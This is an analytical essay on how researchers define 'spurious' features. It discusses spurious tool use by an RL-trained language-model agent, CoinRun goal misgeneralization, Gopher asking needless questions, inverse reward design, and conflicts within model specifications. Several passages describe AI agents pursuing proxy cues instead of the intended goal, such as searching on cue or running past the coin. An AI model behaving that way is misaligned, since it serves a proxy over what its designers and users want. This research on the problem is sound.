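Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, define a spurious attribute as one that correlates with the correct label in training but is "not causally related to the task". They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned reward for a correct final answer. In each run, they attached one cue to every question of one kind, such as a "reference" tag on all the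 factual questions. In training, a model that searched whenever it saw the tag would therefore make the same searches as one that searched whenever the question was factual. They then gave the trained model maths problems, each with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched.

| Cue on factual questions in training | Extra searches, harder maths set (percentage points) | Extra searches, easier maths set (percentage points) |
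|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |

For agents trained without a cue, the difference never exceeded 1.8 points. The largest difference was in an agent trained with a cue, which searched on 40.1% of the easier problems when the cue was present and 0.9% when it was absent. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% against 84.4%), so anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed the change in how often it searched.

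When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to the maths problems, Python calls on factual questions did not rise by a comparable amount. They think this is because the agent learned to answer factual questions well by searching but made little progress in maths, so it had no reliable habit for the cue to trigger. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions instead, extra searches rose by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that a cue's apparent meaning also matters. These explanations fit the results, but they are based on one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, with a single random seed per run.

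The effect shrank sharply as the correlation weakened. With the answer-tag cue, extra searches on the harder maths set fell from 21.7 points at perfect correlation to 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%.

The experiment shows that the cue causes searches, because only the cue changes while the question stays the same. The claim that the cue is irrelevant to the task depends instead on Yang and colleagues' decision to define the task as the question without the tag. A publisher could run the same training but intend the "reference" tag to mean that the user wants a source, attaching it to factual questions because those are the ones it has. If its agent then searched the web on a tagged maths problem, the agent would be following an instruction.

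The paper's formal definition depends less obviously on anyone's aims. Let a prompt consist of a question $x_c$ and possibly a cue $a$, let $\pi$ give the probability that the agent picks a tool, and let $R = 1$ if the final answer earns reward. The agent's use of tool $T_s$ is spurious if

$$\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) \gg \pi(T_s \mid x_c) \quad\text{and}\quad P(R=1 \mid x_c, T_s) \le P(R=1 \mid x_c, T \ne T_s).$$

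The two conditions are that the cue makes the agent much more likely to use the tool, and that the tool does not improve the agent's chance of reward. Anyone can check both by counting. But the notation already divides the prompt into the question and the cue, and the publisher would count its tag as part of the question. The publisher would also use a different $R$, one that rewards a source as well as a right answer.

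The paper's remedy requires a further decision about the task. A second language model judges each tool call, and the agent loses 0.5 reward for each one judged unnecessary. This nearly eliminated the extra searches. The judge's instructions count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, so searching to double-check an answer counts as unnecessary. A user who likes double-checking would have written different instructions, and Yang and colleagues call the judge "a practical design choice rather than a definitive standard".

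### Stability across environments

Another approach, taken in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is to treat a correlation as spurious if it will probably not last in its present form. The paper's example is an image classifier that learns to recognize cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green backgrounds then varies by country, presumably unlike the link between cows and their shape.

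They call each source or set of conditions an environment, and look for features whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. For a feature $\Phi$ of the input $X$ and a target $Y$, this means that for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and any value $h$ that the feature takes in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h].$$

A small example in the paper shows why such features tend to be causes. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise terms for $X_1$ and $Y$ each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise term for $X_2$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ always has a coefficient of 1. The best linear prediction from $X_2$ has a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is about 0.95 in an environment where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about 0.98 in one where $\sigma^2 = 20$. $X_2$ predicts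 $Y$ very well in both environments, but its coefficient changes between them.

In CoinRun, let $Y$ be the reward. If the coin is always at the end, touching the coin and reaching the end both bring 10 in every environment, so both features pass the test. To separate them, the test needs environments that differ in how often the coin is at the end. Suppose the coin is there in 98% of levels in one environment and 90% in another, and an agent runs straight to the end, missing any coin that lies elsewhere. Reaching the end then brings an average reward of 9.8 in the first environment and 9.0 in the second. Touching the coin brings 10 in both, so it is the stable feature.

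Someone had to think of moving the coin, and Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of choice openly in *Spawrious*, a set of dog pictures for testing classifiers. In one version, each breed appears against its own typical background in 97% of the pictures in one training environment and 87% in another. They write that this change in proportion should signal to an algorithm that the correlation is spurious. They had already decided that breed was what mattered, and they varied the background so that an algorithm could learn this, whereas for a landscape classifier they would have varied the dogs.

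Environments can also differ without anyone arranging it. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues described in 2018. The detector was trained on X-rays from three hospitals and had learned to use a metal token that technicians put in the corner of each image. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, but nobody had placed it with a classifier in mind. Comparing hospitals could expose the problem even if no one had considered whether tokens should matter, so the stability criterion is partly independent of intent. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that researchers often discard this information by shuffling data from different sources together.

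If we avoid choosing environments by including all possible ones, no correlation is stable, because, as Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails in some possible environment. For example, there could be a game in which touching a coin reduces reward by 10. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by admitting only environments that leave the average value of the target, given its direct causes, unchanged (they also rule out causal loops and unlimited noise). Across all these environments, a predictor is stable exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the target. If the target is reward, everything may change except how the reward code responds to its inputs. The stability criterion then has the same implications as the reward-code criterion, including the awkward ones about Clara's agents.

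The algorithm that Arjovsky and colleagues built on this idea also struggles when the correlation is strong. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that its performance can then drop dramatically. On the dog pictures, Lynch and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 60.6% for the algorithm and 63.1% for ordinary training, using a small standard network. These results count against the algorithm more than against the criterion, which could be right even if nobody knew how to train a model to meet it.

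### The levels the agent will actually meet

Defenders of stability have a good answer to the problem of choosing environments, since they can use the one where the agent will run. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 definition by Bellamy and colleagues, under which a spurious feature correlates with the label during training but not during deployment. By this definition, whether the end of the level is a spurious cue depends on where the coins are in deployment, regardless of what anyone intended. It is spurious if the coins are in random places, but not if they are always at the end.

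The deployment criterion and the intent criterion disagree when the coin never moves. The end of the level is still spurious by the intent criterion, because the designers would want the agent to follow the coin in an imagined level where it did move. By the deployment criterion, nothing is wrong with an agent that heads for the end. The deployment criterion seems more sensible in this case, because an engineer who knew for certain that the levels would never change would have no practical reason to prefer the coin-seeking agent, though engineers are rarely that certain.

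An experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much a feature's usefulness can depend on where a classifier is used. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and labelled each by whether the digit was 5 or higher, but flipped the label at random a quarter of the time. A classifier that read every digit perfectly would therefore be 75% accurate. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A classifier that relied on colour would therefore be 10% accurate on the test images. If colour had agreed with the label in 85% of them, that classifier would have beaten the one that read the digits.

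Facts about deployment can determine which features are spurious, even when the designer expected otherwise, but only after someone has decided what counts as success. In the hospital example, the new ward's records can show that the patient was by the door and that the robot went to the window, but not whether success means delivering medicine to the window bed or to the patient.

### Human-likeness and harm

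Some researchers hold that a model should use the features a person would use for the same task. Someone who has played video games would surely go for the coin in CoinRun, but largely because game designers put coins in levels for players to collect. The player is guessing what the designer wants, so the criterion still depends on the designer's intent. There is no such convention for choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, and different people might well choose differently.

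The human-likeness criterion is somewhat independent of the designer, because what people do is an empirical matter. But it is not very useful until one specifies which people, and with what instructions. Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies, and that developers often want a system to do better than people, for instance in medical diagnosis. A detector that found an early sign of disease that no doctor uses would fail the test of human-likeness, even though patients would want it.

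Under the harm criterion, a correlation is spurious if relying on it hurts someone. The criterion does not settle the CoinRun case, where neither feature hurts anybody. It does settle the hospital robot case, because going to the window bed leaves a patient without medicine, whatever the designer said or meant, so the nurses are right to object. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects abusive posts. Some minority groups receive a great deal of abuse online, so a mention of such a group is a stable predictor of abuse. But software that relies on this correlation will also block innocent posts that mention those groups, so the correlation is spurious under the harm criterion though not under the stability criterion. People may disagree about which harms count, but that is a moral disagreement, and learning more about the designers' wishes would not resolve it. The harm criterion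 depends less on intent than the others do, but it leaves most features unclassified.

Researchers who study image classifiers also use "harmful" in a narrower sense. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) admits that a proper definition of spurious features "is difficult", but calls one harmful if it alone makes a classifier name an object that is not in the picture. For example, four classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present. Checking this takes no judgement about intent, but somebody first had to decide that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird. One person went through candidate features for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and marked 337 as spurious, of which 322 remained after a second person checked them. These decisions rest on what words like "hummingbird"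 mean, which no single designer controls. Shared language can therefore partly replace the designer's intent when a task has a clear name, but the training levels in CoinRun have no such name.

Murali and colleagues count a spurious feature as harmful if a given network finds it easier to learn than the feature it is supposed to use. They stacked two pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and called the top one spurious. The bottom picture was a coat or a dress. When the top picture was an aeroplane or a car, which are harder to tell apart than a coat and a dress, the network was still 99.0% accurate with the top half blanked out. When the top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easier to tell apart, accuracy without it fell to 50.8%, about the level of chance. Difficulty predicted which picture the network relied on, regardless of intent. But the experimenters decided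 which half was spurious, and if they had wanted a network that reads digits, the one that scored 50.8% would have been using the intended feature.

### How researchers justify the word

Bell and Wang wanted to know which of these standards researchers actually use. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", keeping only papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF, and found 713. From a random sample of 200 they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both of them read and coded these 65 papers independently, then met to compare their readings and agree on a set of categories. With a research assistant, they screened the remaining 513 papers and applied the categories to the 222 that were relevant, for a total of 287. A paper could fall under more than one heading:

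| Why a correlation is undesirable | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Very few papers use the statistical definition of spurious correlation, even though they borrow vocabulary from statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that what makes a correlation spurious is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects "the developer's or user's intent or expectations".

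That phrase combines expectation and intent, which are different. A researcher who expects a correlation to fail next year is making a forecast that next year's data can prove wrong, while a researcher who intends a model to ignore the background is not forecasting anything. The most common justification, generalization, is mainly a matter of expectation, although someone still has to decide which new data count. Relevance is closest to intent, because a feature is relevant only to a task that somebody has in mind. Bell and Wang illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a man holding a fish. The correct label is "tench", so only the fish is relevant, but this follows from the list of available labels, which includes "scuba diver" and not "angler". The survey therefore supports the intent criterion less than its conclusion might suggest.

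Published wording is also limited evidence. Papers often define "spurious" loosely, so the coders had to infer the standard from the reasons a paper gives for caring about the problem. A writer may mention unfairness to minorities to show that the topic matters, without meaning that harm makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang acknowledge that they studied papers rather than observing researchers at work, and they report no figure for how often the coders agreed. Even a perfect record of usage would not show which usage is right, and the 4% who define spuriousness causally could be correct.

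Bell and Wang add that preferring one of these standards to another is a value-laden decision. This is true, but it does not make every verdict depend on intent. Choosing to measure a door's height rather than its width does not determine how tall the door is. Similarly, a designer who adopts the deployment criterion may discover that the feature she meant her agent to follow no longer predicts success in the levels the agent encounters. Under the intent criterion, she could never discover that such a feature was spurious, because that criterion makes any feature she meant the agent to follow a task feature.

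## When the designer never stated the intent

The intent criterion can classify a feature only if the designer had an intention about it, and designers seldom write down what an agent should do in levels they have not imagined. For example, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and wrote that the goal of every level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This description mentions both the coin and the end of the level, two features that later experimenters separated.

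The words after "coin" could simply describe where the coin happens to be, in which case the goal is the coin, wherever it goes. They could also be part of the goal, so that the agent has to reach a coin at the end. On that second reading, the agent has nothing to aim for if the coin is in the middle. The first reading is supported by the code, which gave a reward only for collecting the coin.

The designers' project gave them no reason to choose between the readings. They wanted to measure overfitting, which is when an agent does well on the levels it trained on and worse on others. After training on 100 levels, one of their agents scored 99.4 out of 100 on those levels and 66.6 on new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, it scored about 98 on both. Because the training and test levels came from the same generator, an agent that followed the coin would have earned the same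 scores as one that ran to the end.

Cobbe and colleagues also built CoinRun-Platforms, a game with several coins scattered at random over a larger level. The agent earned 1 for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all. The designers had therefore thought about coins in other places, which makes it more likely that they would have chosen the coin in CoinRun too. But this is weak evidence, because they treated CoinRun-Platforms as a separate and much harder task with its own reward.

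In 2022, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the moved coin. They described the goal as collecting the coin while dodging enemies and obstacles, and stated the coin's usual position in a separate sentence. By then, other researchers had shown that agents could learn to go to the end instead. In CoinRun, stated intent depends on whose statement one uses, although it seems the simplest of the four versions of intent.

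### A needless question

In the arithmetic dialogue, the language model Gopher responded to "6 + 2" by asking "What's 6?" The designers had stated more of their intent here. Their prompt began by describing a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and asks for the value of any unknown. That description included the case with no unknowns, although all ten worked examples had two.

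Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question. Given "9 − 8", for instance, it asked for the value of 8. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, they write that the model always asks the user at least one question, even when it needs no information.

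In a table of intended goals, Shah and colleagues list theirs as "Compute expression with minimal user interaction". The prompt doesn't mention minimizing interaction. This makes no difference for 6 + 2, where asking the user a question is unnecessary under either description. But if a user enters x − x + 2, the computer should ask for x according to the prompt, because x is unknown. According to the table, it should answer 2 immediately, because the value of x doesn't matter. The designers may never have considered such an expression, and either response would be reasonable, so their intent may be clear for 6 + 2 but undecided for x − x + 2.

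### The game with dice

People can also mean to exclude something without having thought of it. Wittgenstein (1953) gives an example in a remark attached to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone tells him to show the children a game, so he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that this was not the sort of game he meant. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, and his objection is still fair.

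A designer who objects when her agent runs past the coin may be in the same position. If her objection is fair, the intent criterion doesn't require that she pictured the new level in advance. But then something other than a past thought must make it true that she meant the coin.

Wittgenstein takes up this problem in sections 185 to 190, using the example of a pupil who has learned to write number series. The teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000 and now tells him to keep adding 2 beyond that. The pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher wants to say he already knew when he gave the order that 1002 should follow 1000. Wittgenstein allows him to say this, but denies that he must have thought of that step at the time. Even if he had, he would not have thought of all the others. Wittgenstein suggests the teacher's claim means that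 if someone had asked him what comes after 1000, he would have said 1002. He compares this to saying that if someone had fallen into the water, one would have jumped in after him.

Wittgenstein rejects the idea that an act of meaning somehow takes every step in advance. In section 190, he says that the criterion for how someone means a formula is, for example, how we always use it and how we learned to use it. The pupil is wrong because he departs from an established practice of adding 2, which the teacher shares with nearly everyone who has been to school.

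If this is right, an unstated intent is often only as definite as the practice behind it. The case for the coin is fairly strong, because players have long collected coins in platform games. The case for yellow lines is much weaker, because there is no tradition of fetching them from mazes. Wittgenstein raises almost the same difficulty in section 73, where he asks what shape a sample of the colour green should have. If it is rectangular, a learner might take it for a sample of a green rectangle. In *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Shawver comments on a nearby passage that it is hard to tell whether someone is pointing to a circle or to its colour. Wittgenstein answers that what a sample stands for depends on how people use it. For a new task in a new maze, people may not have settled on a use.

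### What the designer would have answered

When the teacher claims he would have said 1002, he is appealing to if-asked intent, which is what the designer would have answered if asked before training. This version of the criterion seems well suited to designers who never stated their intent.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised objections that apply to this proposal in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His argument, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), starts with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quaddition:

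$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If so, the person should answer "68 + 57" with 5 rather than 125. Every sum they have ever done fits both functions, just as every training level in CoinRun fits both getting the coin and reaching the end. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind, but still asks which fact about them makes it true that they meant addition.

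A natural answer is that the person was disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that nobody could take them in before dying, so a person has no disposition to add them correctly. A version of quaddition that differs from addition only for those numbers would therefore fit the person's dispositions as well as addition does.

The same argument applies to levels. One rule might be to get the coin in every level, and another to get the coin in levels small enough for the designer to understand but go to the corner in all larger ones. The designer would give the same answers under both rules.

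This objection matters little for CoinRun. The game has 2³² level seeds, the numbers from which it generates levels, and a designer who judged one level per second would need about 136 years to get through them all. But if-asked intent requires only that she would have an answer for any level she was shown, and each level is easy to judge. The objection is more serious when a single case is too much for a person to take in, such as a choice between two programs with ten million lines of code each. The designer may have no disposition to prefer either program, because she could not absorb the description.

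What a designer would say about ten million lines of code if she could think much faster is poor evidence of what she actually meant, because she would then be vastly more intelligent than she is. The philosopher Simon Blackburn defends a similar appeal to dispositions. He argues that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star even though it would decay before it got there, so a person may have dispositions about numbers they could never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on the star without any change to its nature, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain they could also beat the world chess champion, but this does not mean they have the potential to do so now.

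Kripke's other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry when adding, so he answers "19 + 19" with 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a strange function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake.

A designer can have the same problem. Suppose she judges levels from images so small that a coin and a yellow flower look alike, and she consistently points to the flower. The flower is then a task feature under if-asked intent. It is much more natural to say she wanted the coin and misidentified it, but that requires a standard other than her answers. The wording of the question can also mislead her. The designer of the hospital robot might agree that it should go to the window bed in a new ward, then change her answer when she hears that the patient is by the door.

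A defender could count only answers given under good conditions. Jared Warren proposes something like this for addition, where what matters is how a person reliably responds when clear-headed rather than, for instance, drunk or exhausted. This would rule out many of the designer's careless answers. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a clear-headed person could still make systematic errors, such as meaning some other function and answering with the sum by mistake. Excluding this case seems to require adding that the person means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

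David Lewis replied to Kripke differently. He argued that addition is a more natural thing to intend than quaddition, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding means doing something different. This helps rule out a rule like "get the coin in small levels and go to the corner in large ones". It does not help with the choice designers actually face in CoinRun, between "get the coin" and "go to the corner", because both are simple rules that never switch.

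A better reply here is to treat the designer's answer as evidence of her intent rather than as its definition. Kripke's objections show that meaning is hard to reduce to dispositions, but not that asking people what they mean is useless. If the designer says "coin" and later realizes that she was looking at a flower, both her answer and her later realization are evidence about what she wanted. Philosophers who hold that meaning and intention cannot be explained in more basic terms can accept this reply. The drawback is that the criterion no longer comes with a test that settles every case. Some designers will have no view about a level until someone asks, and their answer may then create an intent rather than reveal one.

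### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) centers on the same shift from definition to evidence. It proposes that an agent should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of the reward she intended, and interpret it in light of the levels she had in mind when she wrote it. The reward-code criterion instead applies the code literally in every level.

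In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she had not thought about. Her reward doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. But a reward that did penalize lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps. The robot should therefore treat her view of lava as unknown, rather than conclude that she doesn't mind it.

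The method turns this reasoning into a calculation. Let $\xi$ be a trajectory, and let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of its features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$ that gives the trajectory a reward of $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The true weights are $w^*$, the weights Alice wrote are $\tilde{w}$, and the environment she had in mind is $\tilde{M}$.

1. Predict how the robot would behave in $\tilde{M}$ if it pursued the written reward. Write this prediction as $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$.
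2. Score that behaviour by the true reward.
3. Assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward the higher this score is:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

4. Use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the one she wanted:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w).$$

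The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. At zero she picks at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best. In the second formula, $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average of the features the robot would produce in $\tilde{M}$ under the written reward, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone sees that reward. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that scores all behaviour highly would look likely whatever she wrote.

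Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. The robot drew a sample of possible true rewards from the result of step 4 and planned for the worst of them, instead of maximizing its average estimate of the reward. It drove into lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the written reward literally.

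One version of the experiment closely resembles CoinRun. The robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took Alice's reward literally could drive to the lava if that reward happened to rely on the first sensor. Inverse reward design accounted for the possibility that she could equally well have written a reward based on the other sensor, so the robot using it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

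In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava more often than the literal robot. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its calculation started from squares the classifier had already sorted. This made it harder to find weights that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain those weights were.

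These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they are little evidence of how it would work with real designers. No real designer wrote the rewards in the experiments. The experimenters picked the written reward at random in the simpler versions and fixed it in the harder ones. They acknowledge that their model of how designers make mistakes is simple and that they have not tested it on people. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

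### One hundred levels

A small example shows what an observer can learn about CoinRun with this method. Suppose the observer assigns probability 0.7 to the designer wanting the coin and 0.3 to her wanting the corner. The designer can write one of two rewards, "coin" or "corner", and has 100 levels in mind. The true reward is 1 for each level in which the agent does what she wants, the agent always achieves what the written reward specifies, and $\beta = 1$ applies to the total over all levels.

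If the coin is in the corner in all 100 levels, both written rewards lead to 100 successes, whichever goal she has. A designer who wants the coin therefore writes "coin" with probability

$$\frac{e^{100}}{e^{100} + e^{100}} = 0.5,$$

and so does a designer who wants the corner. Seeing the word "coin" leaves the observer with

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.70.$$

Now suppose that the coin is somewhere else in 2 of the levels, and that going to one feature there means missing the other. Writing the reward that matches her goal gives 100 successes, and writing the other gives 98. A designer who wants the coin now writes "coin" with probability $e^{100}/(e^{100}+e^{98}) \approx 0.881$, while one who wants the corner writes it with probability about 0.119. The observer's probability that she wants the coin becomes

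$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.881}{0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119} \approx 0.945.$$

The same calculation for other numbers of levels gives:

| Levels in which the features separate | Probability she wants the coin if she wrote "coin" | Probability she wants the coin if she wrote "corner" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.015 |

The results depend heavily on applying $\beta$ to the total. If it applied to the average per level instead, 2 separating levels out of 100 would raise the probability only from 0.70 to about 0.704. Nobody has measured which choice is closer to how designers behave. The first row is the same either way, because the two written rewards always earn the same when the features never separate.

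Even a probability of 0.945 may not be enough for the agent to decide what to do. If it plans for the worst reward in a sample of 50, the sample has about a 94% chance of including the corner at least once. In a level where the agent can reach only one of the two features, both choices then have a worst case of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important, and with these someone would actually ask the question that if-asked intent leaves hypothetical.

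The example also assumes that she wants one or the other. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original paper, describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly". But if she has never distinguished the coin from the corner, there may be no preference for her to know. One can add this as a third possibility, in which she is equally happy with either feature. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the coin, 0.2 for the corner and 0.3 for no preference, the word "coin" with 2 separating levels changes them to about 0.72, 0.04 and 0.24. To include the possibility that no intent exists, the observer must decide in advance how likely it is.

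### Should the word "coin" count?

When the features never separate, the designer could write "coin" in capital letters throughout her code and the observer's estimate would stay at 0.70. This is because the written reward enters the formula only through the behaviour it produces in the levels she had in view. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues endorse this result. They write that two rewards which would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". (In the example they are not equally likely, because the observer began by favouring the coin.)

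Inverse reward design ignores the designer's wording, which is sometimes a merit. Clara wanted an agent that collects coins, but she rewarded reaching column 9 because the code was quicker to type. An observer who relied on her wording would conclude that she cared about the column, while inverse reward design would leave open whether she cared about the column or the coins. It is also right about lava, since Alice left lava out of her reward only because she hadn't thought of it.

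But most programmers who write "coin" probably have coins in mind. Suppose that, even when the levels never separate the features, 90% of designers who want the coin write "coin", compared with 40% of those who want the corner. Seeing the word would then raise the observer's probability that the designer wants the coin from 0.70 to 0.84. Inverse reward design excludes this evidence by assuming that designers care only about results in the levels they are considering. Other models allow for it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the written reward approximates the true one and, given the true reward, does not depend on the environment. Under that assumption, a designer who wants coins could be more likely to write "coin" than one who wants the corner, even if the coin never moves.

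Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". This comparison seems to count against ignoring a word such as "coin" in a request. If someone asks a friend to fetch the coin from the corner and it has rolled under a chair, the friend will look under the chair, because the friend takes "coin" as a sign of what the speaker wants, even if every previous coin was in the corner.

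The method therefore correctly gives no weight to what a designer left out, but it should give some weight to a word she chose. One could correct this by estimating how often designers with different goals use each word, or by including levels that the designer imagined but never built. If she imagined two levels with the coin elsewhere while writing the code, the word "coin" would count as it does in the third row of the table, but an observer with only the code and the training levels cannot tell whether she did.

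## When designers' intents conflict

A designer who writes "coin" in her reward code without saying what she means by it may still have a single aim, but intents can also conflict. One designer may have two aims, with a feature spurious under one but not the other. Members of a team may disagree, or someone may use an environment for a purpose other than the one it was built for. All three cases are problems for the intent criterion, but a fix that works for a team may not work for a game that strangers download.

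### One designer with two aims

Suppose a designer wants an agent on the five-by-five grid to collect the coin and to be in the top-right corner within six moves. In training, the coin is in that corner, so every shortest route satisfies both instructions. If the coin is moved to the top left, the agent needs at least ten moves to collect it and then reach the top-right corner, so it can't follow both. The top-right corner is a spurious cue under the first instruction but a task feature under the second. The designer could keep training agents without noticing this conflict, because they can follow both instructions in every level her generator produces.

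If the designer would rank the coin first when asked, the criterion can use that ranking. The difficulty remains only if she has no ranking, and then asking her more about what she meant will not help.

A person can also have conflicting intents without being careless. Mac Callum, in *Legislative Intent* (1966), splits the question of what a single legislator intended into seven, including how he meant his words to be understood, what he wanted the law to achieve, and what he wanted it to do for his career. People may understand a law exactly as its author expected and still not produce the result he wanted. A designer might write "collect the coin" and mean it literally, while her purpose is to find out whether agents can learn to get past obstacles. An agent that skips the coin and runs to the end has not done what she wrote, but it has served her purpose. Mac Callum points out that always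 interpreting an author's words to suit her purpose rules out the possibility that she chose a poor means of achieving it.

Companies that build language models write down their intents in model specifications, long documents that set out how a model should behave and help to shape its training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that bring the principles in such documents into conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. They tripled the number of requests by adding versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than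 410,000 requests remained. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on a request $x$ among a set of models $M$ as

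$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. In other words, they took the value on which the models' scores were more spread out. Among 300,000 of the requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

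These totals do not show how often one company's intents conflict. The requests were designed to be difficult, and models from different companies may differ because the companies want different things. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because OpenAI trained all five to follow the same published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it, and answers they found ambiguous counted as failures.

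| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most relevant here because when five models give quite different answers to a request and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues read examples of such requests and found principles that directly contradict each other and wording that allows several interpretations. But all five models could also fail because they share a flaw from training, so these percentages don't measure how often the principles contradict each other.

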